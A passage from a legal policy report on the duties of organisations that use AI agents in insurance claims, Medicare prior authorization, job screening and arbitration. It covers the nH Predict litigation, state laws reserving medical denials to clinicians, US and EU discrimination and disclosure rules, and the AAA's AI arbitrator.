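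Even a reliable value for *e* would describe the insurer's denials, not the accuracy of nH Predict's estimates. The complaint's claim that only 0.2% of patients appeal is also weak, because the figure comes from Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of health plan. Only two of the first five patients the complaint describes won a formal appeal. These five are not a random sample either, but their cases do not suggest that reviewers reverse nearly every denial they review.

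UnitedHealth asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota to dismiss all seven claims. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five and let two proceed. Patients must normally finish Medicare's appeals process before suing, and none of these had. Tunheim excused them because the alleged cycle of repeated denials would make finishing the process futile and the delay could cause irreparable harm. The dismissed claims included insurance bad faith and breaches of state laws on unfair claims handling. He dismissed them because Medicare Advantage rules override state law on the same subject, and ruling on those claims would have required him to decide whether the denials, or the use of nH Predict, were reasonable.

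The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith and fair dealing. UnitedHealth's policy documents told customers that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on their care. The court can decide whether the company kept that promise without applying Medicare's standards. DLA Piper (2025) argued that this reasoning could lead to similar suits by patients and governments.

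The ruling gives patients limited protection because an insurer can rewrite its policy documents. If UnitedHealth had promised nothing about who decides, these patients might have had no legal claim left. The federal rule on individual circumstances would still have applied, but they would have had to rely on CMS to enforce it. However, an insurer that deletes the promise has to consider how customers will react to learning that software may decide, so the ruling may at least lead insurers to write more honest policy documents.

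**What UnitedHealth must disclose.** In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over at least some of the material in all seven categories that the patients had requested. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), this includes documents on:

- how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions
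- the savings UnitedHealth expected on this kind of care when it bought naviHealth
- how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care
- what its internal AI Review Board did to oversee the tool.

Most of this can go back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict, so the patients can compare the company's practices before and after. The order cites a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the change. The timing fits the patients' account, though other changes at the company could have contributed.

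UnitedHealth can withhold the tool's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines. This should weaken the patients' case less than it might seem, because their remaining claims depend on who made the decisions, and instructions to staff are better evidence of that than code. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) argues that the ruling's principles extend to other types of insurance. If so, any insurer with an AI committee should expect opposing lawyers to obtain its minutes in a lawsuit.

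The court has not certified the case as a class action, and the patients' motion is due on 31 December 2026. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) set fact-finding to end in March 2027 and required the case to be ready for trial by about 6 December 2027. The parties also dispute damages. The patients argue in the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that customers overpaid for plans that did not provide the promised review. In August UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally refuse to second-guess prices filed with a regulator.

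Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer that naviHealth served, faces a similar suit. In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky dismissed part of it and let the rest proceed (*Memorandum Opinion & Order*).

### WISeR brings AI review to traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorization. Potter puts the 2023 total at fewer than 400,000 reviews, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. CMS is now testing wider use of prior authorization through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The pilot began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run through 2031.

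WISeR covers selected services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. In each state a technology company uses AI and other tools to review requests. A provider can ask for approval before treatment, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The software can speed up an approval, but a licensed clinician must confirm any recommendation not to pay. Providers can resubmit a refused request or appeal a denied claim.

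CMS pays the companies a share of the spending that their reviews prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse. CMS responds that it adjusts the payments for quality, audits the companies and can penalise them for wrongful denials. These safeguards help only if CMS can detect wrongful denials, but some patients will not contest a refusal.

Savings alone cannot show that the WISeR pilot works, because refusing a useful operation saves as much money as refusing a useless one. To evaluate the pilot, CMS would need independent doctors to examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed, and to follow what happened to the patients.

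### State laws that reserve medical denials to clinicians

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the model for many state laws. It covers state-regulated health plans and insurers, and the contractors that review care for them. A software tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. They must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

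An insurer can still use AI in its reviews, under these conditions:

- The tool must use the patient's own clinical history, records and circumstances, and may not rely solely on data about a group.
- It may not replace a health provider's decision-making, discriminate unlawfully, or directly or indirectly harm the patient.
- The insurer must apply it fairly, and its criteria must comply with state and federal law.
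- The insurer's written policies must disclose how it uses and oversees the tool, and state regulators must be able to inspect it.
- The insurer must periodically review the tool's performance and results, and revise it to improve accuracy.
- Patient data may serve only the tool's stated purpose.

California's condition on group data closely fits nH Predict, but the reasoning in *Lokken* suggests that the state could not enforce the condition against a Medicare Advantage plan, the type of plan at issue in that case.

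The word "delay" could matter as much as "deny", because when an agent only approves requests and leaves the rest to staff, the patients referred to staff wait longer. An insurer would probably argue that this wait is ordinary clinical review, which California already limits to five business days for routine requests and 72 hours for urgent ones. That argument seems right when the queue is short, but it is less convincing if the insurer has cut so many clinical staff that referred requests routinely take the whole period.

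SB 1120's clinician requirement also does not apply when an agent refuses a claim on non-medical grounds, such as a policy exclusion, a hospital outside the insurer's network or a missing form. An insurer therefore needs to check how its agent classifies refusals, because labelling a medical judgement as "insufficient documentation" would avoid the law's main protection.

Other states have adopted the idea with different wording:

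| State law | Limit on denials | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 815 | An automated system may not make an adverse determination, "wholly or partly" | September 2025 |
| Maryland HB 820 | Close to California's rule | October 2025 |
| Nebraska LB 77 | AI may not be the "sole basis" of a medical-necessity denial | January 2026 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director must personally review the denial and use independent judgement | July 2026 |
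| Georgia SB 444 | AI may not issue a denial until a qualified person has reviewed the case with a clinical peer | January 2027 |

Nebraska's test is the easiest to satisfy, because an insurer could point to almost any human contribution. In Texas, a patient could argue that a physician who simply adopted an agent's recommendation let the agent make part of the decision. Arizona sets a standard for the medical director, so no one has to determine how much the software did.

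PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) cites a review by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, which found that four more states enacted restrictions between April and July 2026. The article reports that Georgia's law expressly lets AI take part in decisions and does not require insurers to tell patients or providers about it. A patient in Georgia may therefore have a right to a human decision but not know she has any reason to question whether she got one.

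### Self-funded employer plans

About two-thirds of American workers with employer health coverage are in self-funded plans, in which the employer pays claims from its own money. The employer usually hires an insurer to process the claims, so a worker's card may carry an insurance company's name. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a federal law from 1974, lets states regulate insurance but forbids them to treat these plans as insurers. State laws like SB 1120 therefore generally do not protect members of self-funded plans.

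Federal rules require a plan to give specific reasons for a denial and, if asked, the clinical explanation behind a medical one. On appeal, someone other than the original decision-maker must review the case afresh and consult a health professional on medical questions. But the federal claims regulation does not expressly require a clinician to make the first denial, so an agent could issue it.

ERISA also limits what a patient can recover when a claim is wrongly denied. She can sue for the benefit and perhaps her legal costs, but generally not for harm caused by the delay or for punitive damages. An employer that wants California's protection for its workers can write that protection into the contract with its claims processor. The employer should also ask for the right to inspect denials, because ERISA requires the people who run a plan to act in its members' interests.

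### Property and motor claims

No general American rule requires a human to decide a claim for a damaged roof or a dented car. The main duties come from state laws on unfair claims practices, most of them based on a model law written by state insurance commissioners. An insurer must investigate reasonably before it refuses to pay, attempt a fair and prompt settlement once its liability is reasonably clear, and explain a denial accurately. These laws predate AI and apply however the insurer reaches its decision.

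If Laura's food had spoiled in an American state, the error with the weather station could have breached two of these duties. Checking only one station may not be a reasonable investigation, and "no qualifying event occurred" would be a false explanation. Under the commissioners' model, though, an isolated mistake is usually not enough. The regulator must show that the insurer consciously disregarded the law or broke it often enough to indicate a general business practice. A general practice is easier to prove when an agent decides claims, because the agent may repeat the same error for every customer near that station.

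The duty to be prompt gives insurers a good reason to use agents. Claims Journal's *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (2026) reports that US claims take an average of 22.3 days to resolve for motor and 23.9 days for home. Quick payment serves the customer well, but a customer whose claim is refused after five minutes may ask what the insurer investigated.

In many states only the regulator can enforce these laws, but customers can often sue for bad faith instead. Under a common test, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court set out in 1978, the customer must show that the insurer had no reasonable basis for refusing the claim and that it knew this or recklessly disregarded it. A customer who wins may recover more than the policy amount, sometimes including punitive damages, which can make it worth suing over a modest claim.

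The second part is harder to apply to an agent, which legally has no state of mind. A court would look at what people at the insurer knew. If managers used the agent after seeing test results that showed it often chose the wrong weather station, the customer would have a strong argument. A court might also consider it reckless to avoid such tests.

Lawyers at Cohen Ziffer, a firm that represents policyholders, advise customers to request an AI tool's training data. Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling* reports their view that software built to optimise payouts could strengthen a bad-faith case. An insurer can reply that software treats similar claims the same way, and that controlling overpayment is legitimate. Both points are fair, but treating claims the same way does not excuse an insurer whose tool regularly offers less than the policy requires.

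Some customers also allege discrimination. In *Kelly v. State Farm*, filed in Alabama in October 2025, homeowners say that the insurer's algorithms give Black and other non-white policyholders worse claims handling. These are allegations, as in *Lokken*.

### The commissioners' model bulletin

In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners issued a model bulletin on AI that covers claims, pricing and underwriting. Lawson, Wang and Hopkins, in *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation*, count 23 states and Washington, D.C., that had adopted it by late 2025, some with changes. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for governing AI, make senior managers responsible for it, and document and test their systems. They should also examine their suppliers and seek contract terms that allow audits.

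The bulletin explains what regulators expect under existing laws, including those on unfair claims practices, and warns insurers what examiners may ask to see. It creates no new offence. Its recommendation to test for bias has had limited effect so far. Lawson and colleagues report that nearly a third of health insurers do not regularly test for it.

Consumer groups want a binding model law, while the industry says existing rules may be enough and that regulators should first identify a gap in them. The industry's argument is reasonable for refusals that break a clear duty. Existing law is weaker on suppliers, because insurance departments do not directly regulate the companies that sell claims software. The commissioners have been working on a separate model law for these suppliers and on a tool for examining insurers' AI systems.

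### Exemptions in Colorado and the EU

Colorado's new general law on automated decisions expressly covers insurance "claims adjudication" from 1 January 2027. But an insurer that is subject to an older Colorado law on algorithms and consumer data automatically counts as compliant in its insurance business, without having to prove that it obeyed the older law.

That 2021 law prohibits unfair discrimination and covers claims management. It does not give everyone whose claim is refused the new act's right to an explanation within 30 days or its right to request human review. The insurance commissioner may adopt rules on notices to consumers, which could restore some of these protections.

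A second exemption removes most duties from organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. These include health insurers and most employer health plans, doctors and hospitals. They only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, plus some details if the technology helps decide who gets financial assistance. The act also excludes fraud prevention technology from its definition of a consequential decision. If a fraud prevention agent holds up an honest claim for weeks, even an insurer with no other exemption could argue that the act does not apply to that step.

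The EU AI Act leaves a different gap because its high-risk list omits insurance claims. From December 2027, an agent that sets the price of a private health policy will be high-risk, while one that refuses to pay for surgery under the same policy generally will not. Lawmakers had a reason to focus on pricing, which can shut people out of cover altogether, but a refused claim can do comparable damage, and it comes when the person is already ill.

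A claims agent could still fall under the Act's high-risk list in two situations. A public health insurer may use it to decide who is eligible for care, which the Act covers under public services. Or a private insurer may use the agent's findings to set a customer's next life or health premium, which could make the system part of risk assessment or pricing. For other claims agents, the GDPR still restricts solely automated refusals. In August 2025, the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, issued an opinion on how existing insurance law applies to AI outside the high-risk list. EIOPA expects governance in proportion to the risk, including human oversight and records, but the opinion adds no new legal duties.

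## Duties when an agent screens job applicants

An employer owes a job applicant much less than an insurer owes a policyholder. The employer and applicant have no contract, and an American employer can generally turn down a qualified person without saying why, as long as the real reason is lawful. Most limits on a screening agent therefore come from discrimination law. Newer state laws also require notices and, in a few states, explanations.

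### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law on job discrimination. It bars employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other federal laws cover age and disability.

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and the applicant must prove that the employer intended it. Intent is easiest to prove when someone has written the rule into the software. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal age discrimination case alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to the government's complaint, one applicant discovered this when she applied twice with different birth dates and got an interview only with the more recent one.

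Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group more than others without a good enough business reason, whether or not the harm was intended. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the doctrine to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Congress later wrote the doctrine into Title VII.

Suppose the retailer's agent marks down gaps in employment. Half of the 2,000 applicants are women, but only 18 of the 60 people whose applications the recruiter reads are. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, outlines how such a claim has traditionally worked:

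1. The applicant shows that a specific practice caused a significant statistical disparity.
2. The employer must justify the practice. Under the statute, it has to prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative was available.

An agent complicates the first step, because the applicant may be unable to tell whether it penalised the gap, the wording of the CV or both. But under Title VII, the applicant can challenge the selection process as a whole if a court accepts that its parts cannot be separated.

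To justify the ranking, the retailer needs evidence that people who rank highly do the job better, not just that they resemble the current staff. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) gives the example of a tool that rejects women because it mimics a male-dominated workforce.

The third step may be easier with an agent than with a traditional test. The retailer can hide the employment gaps, rerun the same applications and compare the two shortlists. If it finds a disparity, it has to change the criterion for everyone. It cannot add points to every woman's score, because Title VII also forbids adjusting test scores by sex or race.

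### The federal retreat since 2025

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII against private employers. In January 2025 it removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. In April, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and in September the EEOC moved to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone.

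The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises federal agencies on the law, concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The opinion's main argument, as Knappenberger reports it, is that holding employers liable without regard to likely intent pushes them towards decisions based on race. The office would presume that selection procedures are job-related and leave liability only for irrational or arbitrary ones. It would also require stronger proof of causation and an alternative that works equally well for the employer.

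On that reading the retailer would barely have to defend its ranking, because an employer can always say that steady employment suggests reliability.

Former agency leaders dispute the opinion, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They argue that the Supreme Court has applied disparate impact law for years without finding a conflict with equal protection, and that the department relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The wording of Title VII also supports their position, because it puts the burden of proving job-relatedness on the employer. A court could therefore adopt the department's presumption only if it found a constitutional reason to override the text.

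The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims survive. Before suing, an applicant must still file a charge with the EEOC, usually within 180 days, or 300 where a state agency enforces a similar law. She can then sue even if the EEOC drops the matter.

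The applicant loses an investigator who can demand the employer's data before anyone goes to court. On her own, she has to allege a disparity without seeing the other 1,999 applications. If she wins, she also recovers less than she would in a disparate treatment case, because Title VII allows back pay and court orders for disparate impact but no compensatory or punitive damages.

Employers may also lose some official advice on how to meet their duty under Title VII. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978, explain how to measure adverse impact and how to show that a test is job-related. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. The law firm Ogletree Deakins found that final action was projected for November 2026, with an effective date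 in January 2027, and that no final rule had been issued when it wrote. Employers should check the current status, but rescission would not repeal Title VII or change their duty under it.

### California's duties from advert to offer

California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions took effect on 1 October 2025 and apply to employers with five or more employees. They cover any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about employment. That is much broader than what the state's privacy rules cover, and it probably includes the version of the retailer's agent that only summarises applications.

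The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) attaches duties to each stage of hiring:

| Stage | What an agent might do | The employer's main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Choose who sees a job advert | Not exclude people or express a preference on a protected ground |
| Screening | Filter applicants by availability | If the filter has an adverse impact, show that the job requires it and let applicants request an accommodation |
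| Interview | Score answers, voice or facial expressions | Avoid discrimination, which may mean accommodating a disability or religious practice |
| Ranking | Order the applicants | If the ranking has an adverse impact, show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity |
| Offer | Check for criminal convictions | Assess the person's own history against the duties of the job before withdrawing an offer |

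The sourcing duty is the hardest for a private person to enforce, because someone who never saw an advert does not know what she missed. The regulations count a person as an applicant if she can prove that discrimination deterred her from applying, but she could not prove that an agent deterred her by hiding the advert.

An agent can also accidentally break California's rule on criminal records. An employer there may not consider an applicant's criminal history until it has made a conditional offer, with some exceptions, such as jobs for which the law requires a background check. The ban covers internet searches and automated systems. If the retailer gives its screening agent a search tool and asks it to "find out more" about the top 60, the agent may put an old conviction into its context before anyone has an offer. The employer should block such searches at the screening stage, because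 it cannot easily show afterwards that the conviction had no effect on the ranking.

Federal policy is moving the other way. Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reports that in October the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 advice on screening people with criminal records. The vote does not change California's rule, and the end of the Uniform Guidelines should not change it either, because California adopted their 1978 text into its own regulations.

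**Testing for bias.** California's regulations make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim, along with the quality of the tests and how the employer responded to the results. They do not directly require testing, although Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues write in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* that they do. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* describes the effect well. An employer that never tests has a weaker defence, but one that finds a problem and does not act on it may be worse off still. New York City, by contrast, requires bias audits of some hiring tools.

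### Accommodation when an agent runs the interview

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires employers with at least 15 employees to make reasonable accommodations for disabled applicants, unless doing so would cause undue hardship. It also forbids medical questions before a job offer. A test that screens out a person because of a disability must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. Disabled applicants have lost less protection in the federal retreat than others have, because an individual can challenge such a test without group statistics and the Justice Department's 2026 opinion concerns Title VII.

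An agent that conducts video interviews and scores speed of answers, tone of voice and eye contact could mark down an applicant who stammers, one who is autistic and one with facial paralysis, even though all three could do the job. Accommodations might include written questions, extra time, captions or a human interviewer. California's regulations mention systems that analyse voice and facial expressions or measure reaction time. The California Civil Rights Council also warns that puzzles and games that draw out information about a disability may be unlawful medical inquiries.

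Applicants usually have to ask for an accommodation, so they need to know what the agent measures. Someone with facial paralysis has no reason to object to a "short video interview" if they don't know that the agent scores facial expressions. The employer should describe what the agent scores and offer an alternative before the interview starts.

The employer also needs to decide how to rank an applicant who receives an alternative assessment as an accommodation. If a human interviews that applicant and the agent scores everyone else, the applicant may have no score and drop to the bottom of the list.

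In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint on behalf of a Deaf employee who sought a promotion at the software company Intuit. She alleges that Intuit refused her request for human captioning in a video interview on the HireVue platform, and that she received feedback to practise active listening. HireVue says Intuit did not use its AI assessment for that interview. Captions would matter even if that is true, because a person who cannot follow the questions is at a disadvantage whether a human or an AI scores the answers.

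### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois HB 3773 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It amends the state's Human Rights Act to bar employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, hiring and other employment decisions, or from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. A complainant does not need to prove that the employer intended to discriminate. People can complain to the state's human rights department and later sue.

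The Illinois act also requires employers to give notice when they use AI for these decisions. The notice clause mentions employees but not applicants, even though the decisions include recruitment and hiring. A cautious employer would tell applicants too and check the department's rules on the form and timing of the notice.

Connecticut's law came later and relies more on disclosure. Evans, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *Connecticut’s New AI Law Mandates Disclosure of Automated Employment-Related Decision Technology*, say the governor signed it on 27 May, while the law firm Mintz (2026) gives the date as 2 June. The discrepancy doesn't affect any of the deadlines.

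Under a part of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) that has applied since 1 October 2026, using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination complaint. A court or the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of bias testing.

The notice duties cover tools that an employer deploys on or after 1 October 2027 and that are a substantial factor in a decision. Before the decision, the employer must tell the applicant in writing:

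- that it uses the tool, the tool's trade name and its purpose
- what kind of decision it will make
- which categories of personal data the tool will analyse, where they come from and how the tool will assess them
- how to contact the employer.

The act does not require employers to explain a rejection or offer an appeal. Employers may withhold trade secrets if they say they are doing so and give the basis for it. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice duties. Until the end of 2027, the attorney general may give an employer 60 days to fix a violation.

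The start date may leave a loophole. The act defines "deploy" as putting a tool into use, so an employer that switched on its agent in September 2027 could claim that the notice duties never apply. The better reading is probably that the employer deploys the tool again each time the tool generates an output for a decision, since the notice has to come before each decision. But employers can still argue otherwise, and they have a year to prepare that argument.

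### The hiring exception in California's privacy rules

From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will let employers use some hiring tools without offering applicants an opt-out or a human appeal. To qualify, according to National Law Review, the business must use the tool solely to assess the applicant's ability to perform at work, and the tool must work as intended without unlawful discrimination.

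The word "solely" could exclude more tools than employers expect. Ogletree Deakins notes that employers also use these tools to look for fraud or identity theft, which is not an assessment of ability. The retailer could run the fraud check separately, but it would then have to consider whether that check makes a decision without human involvement.

The second condition depends on the agent's results, so an employer that has never tested its agent cannot know whether it qualifies for the exception. An applicant may learn that the employer offers no opt-out, but she cannot find out whether the agent works as intended. The exception has a reasonable purpose, since applicants who opted out of a valid skills test would be hard to compare with those who took it. That reason applies much less to an appeal, which comes after everyone has taken the same test.

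The exception does not remove the duty to give notice. Inside Privacy's *Navigating California's New and Emerging AI Employment Regulations* adds that the rules apply to technology already in use before the January deadline.

### The Eightfold suit and the right to see a file

A lawsuit against Eightfold AI, which sells hiring software to large employers, could give applicants rights that no AI law provides. The suit relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 federal law that covers background checks as well as credit reports.

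If a company is a "consumer reporting agency" under the act, an employer must tell the applicant and get her written permission before obtaining a report from it. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. She can then dispute errors, and the agency must investigate, normally within 30 days.

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed the *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. complaint* in a California state court on 20 January 2026. Their claims include violations of California's background check and unfair competition laws. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), they allege that Eightfold compiles data from online sources, including social media profiles, and sells candidate rankings. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* says Eightfold allegedly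 produces a dossier and a "likelihood of success" score from 0 to 5. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the software also allegedly labels people, for instance as a "team player" or "introvert", before any human reads their applications.

In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argued that it makes software that employers build into their own systems, that the software analyses information applicants provide, and that the act does not cover such internal use. The case is now in federal court in northern California, and the motion appears to still be pending.

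Whether Eightfold counts as an agency under the statute depends largely on where its data came from. If the software only scores the CV an applicant sent the employer, Eightfold looks like a supplier of a tool, and the employer is evaluating its own files. If Eightfold adds information it gathered elsewhere, it looks much more like a background check company. The plaintiffs can also cite the statute's definition of an agency, which includes companies that evaluate information about people as well as those that assemble it.

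The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supported a similar reading in 2024 but withdrew that guidance in May 2025. Eightfold has a strong reason to fight because the act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, so a class of a million applicants could claim $100 million to $1 billion.

Winning would help applicants most with factual errors. An applicant could correct a record that merged her work history with someone else's, but she would have less to dispute if the facts were right and the agent had given her a low score of 2.

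### Why rejected applicants rarely complain

A rejected job applicant often gets two polite sentences or no reply, so it is harder for her to check the decision than for a customer whose insurance claim is refused. The customer usually gets a letter with a reason, knows what she lost, and can compare the reason with her policy. The applicant has no right to the job, and if the employer says that others were a better match, she cannot check this without their applications. LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes* (2026) quotes Kistler telling the New York Times that "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issue".

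The employer may not know the reason either. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing law to AI hiring tools, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons no one can adequately explain.

In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Meister* that EU equality law does not entitle a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination to learn whether the employer hired someone else, though a court may take into account a complete refusal to answer.

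American law is beginning to require more disclosure, but unevenly:

| Law | What a rejected applicant can learn | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Usually nothing until she sues | In force |
| FCRA | The report behind the rejection, before it becomes final | In force; its application to AI screening is in dispute |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Perhaps that the employer uses AI | In force |
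| California privacy rules | How the agent works and, on request, how it was used on her | Apply from 1 January 2027, only without human involvement |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The agent's role and the reasons for the outcome | Applies from 1 January 2027; caught up in a lawsuit |
| Connecticut's act | The tool's name and the data it uses, but no reasons | Notice duties cover tools deployed from 1 October 2027 |

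Colorado goes furthest. The August draft of its rules would require an employer to disclose the actual score if it drove the rejection, and to identify any inference the employer relied on. Fisher Phillips warns that a tool will be unusable for Colorado jobs if its vendor cannot supply the main reasons for an individual result. In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses AI and consumer report data to choose 10 interviewees from 87 applicants. The employer could satisfy the rule with its FCRA notices if it added information about the applicants' new rights. Many vendors deny that they produce consumer reports, so employers should not count on being able to use FCRA notices this way.

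Even a full explanation covers only one application, so it cannot show a pattern across many. Connecticut's modest requirement to name the tool could help, because someone rejected by six employers that all name the same product would at least have a reason to look for others with the same experience.

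## Duties when an agent decides disputes or budgets

An insurer decides claims that it would have to pay itself, and an employer chooses its own staff, but in most disputes a third party decides. What an agent may do in a dispute depends first on whether both parties agreed to it. Arbitration gets its authority from a contract, so the parties can accept a good deal of automation. A defendant in a small-claims court has signed no such contract, and a user whose account a platform has closed did not choose the platform's complaints team.

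| Dispute | Basis | Main limit on an agent | Where the loser can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration between US businesses | Consent | The parties' agreement and a fair hearing (in force); California's ban on delegating decisions (enacted, due to apply from January 2027) | Court, on narrow grounds |
| Complaint to an online platform in the EU | Imposed | Qualified staff must supervise, and automation may not decide alone (in force) | A certified outside body, or court |
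| US credit card billing dispute | Imposed | Deadlines and a written explanation (in force) | Regulator or court |
| Small claim in an EU court | Imposed | The right to a fair hearing (in force); high-risk duties under the AI Act (apply from December 2027) | Usually an appeal, though some countries limit it |

### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private disputes, launched an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the tool handles only construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses. Both sides must opt in. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the association trained the tool on more than 1,500 past construction awards.

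The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes how a case proceeds:

1. Each side files its position, evidence and legal authorities. The tool summarises them, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
2. The tool writes an account of the case, with a timeline, both sides' positions and the key issues. The parties can comment on it for the human arbitrator.
3. The human arbitrator edits the tool's summaries of the key issues, then reads its analysis of each issue and gives it feedback.
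4. The tool drafts a proposed award, and the arbitrator revises it where needed and issues it.

The parties never see the analysis in step 3 or the draft in step 4, but parties to an ordinary arbitration don't see drafts either. The bigger change is that the arbitrator reads a complete decision before writing one. In the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator*, a supporter of the project acknowledges that cynics expect arbitrators to rubber-stamp the drafts, but says he prefers not to be cynical. The association could test that hope by publishing how often arbitrators change the proposed outcome.

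Evidence from real use is scarce. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not issued its first award as of March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it. The association's website nonetheless lists resolution times 20–25% faster and cost savings of at least 35% as "early results". The same figures appear in a sheet the American Arbitration Association (2025) produced in October, before the launch, so they are probably projections. The association has also said that cases would take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a reduction of 40–50%.

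A related product, the Resolution Simulator, uses the same technology to model how an arbitrator might decide a case, based on one side's submission. The association hopes it will persuade sceptics. But a company that can afford to run twenty versions of its argument could learn which wording gets the most favourable result, then file that version in a real case.

Consent is fairly solid when two building firms choose the tool to settle an unpaid invoice. It would be weaker in consumer and employment disputes, which the association plans to expand into, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). Parties can agree to the tool in advance, so a phone company could put that agreement in its standard terms, and customers would accept it by buying a phone.

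### When a court will set an award aside

Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, a US court may set aside an arbitration award for fraud or corruption, for evident bias, for misconduct such as refusing to hear material evidence, or because the arbitrator exceeded the powers the parties granted. An ordinary mistake of law is not enough. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, told Bloomberg Government that he doubts a hallucinated citation alone "would be enough".

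Someone challenging an award because AI wrote it therefore usually has to argue that the arbitrator exceeded their powers, since the parties appointed a person to decide. That argument should be weaker if the parties expressly consented to the AI tool, because they chose how their arbitrator would work. Whether consent could make an award enforceable if it was made entirely by AI is an open question. The act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements on their terms, which favours enforcing such an award. But Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, considers a purely AI award questionable, and the Supreme Court has described arbitration as a process before a neutral third party. A court would have to decide whether software can be that third party.

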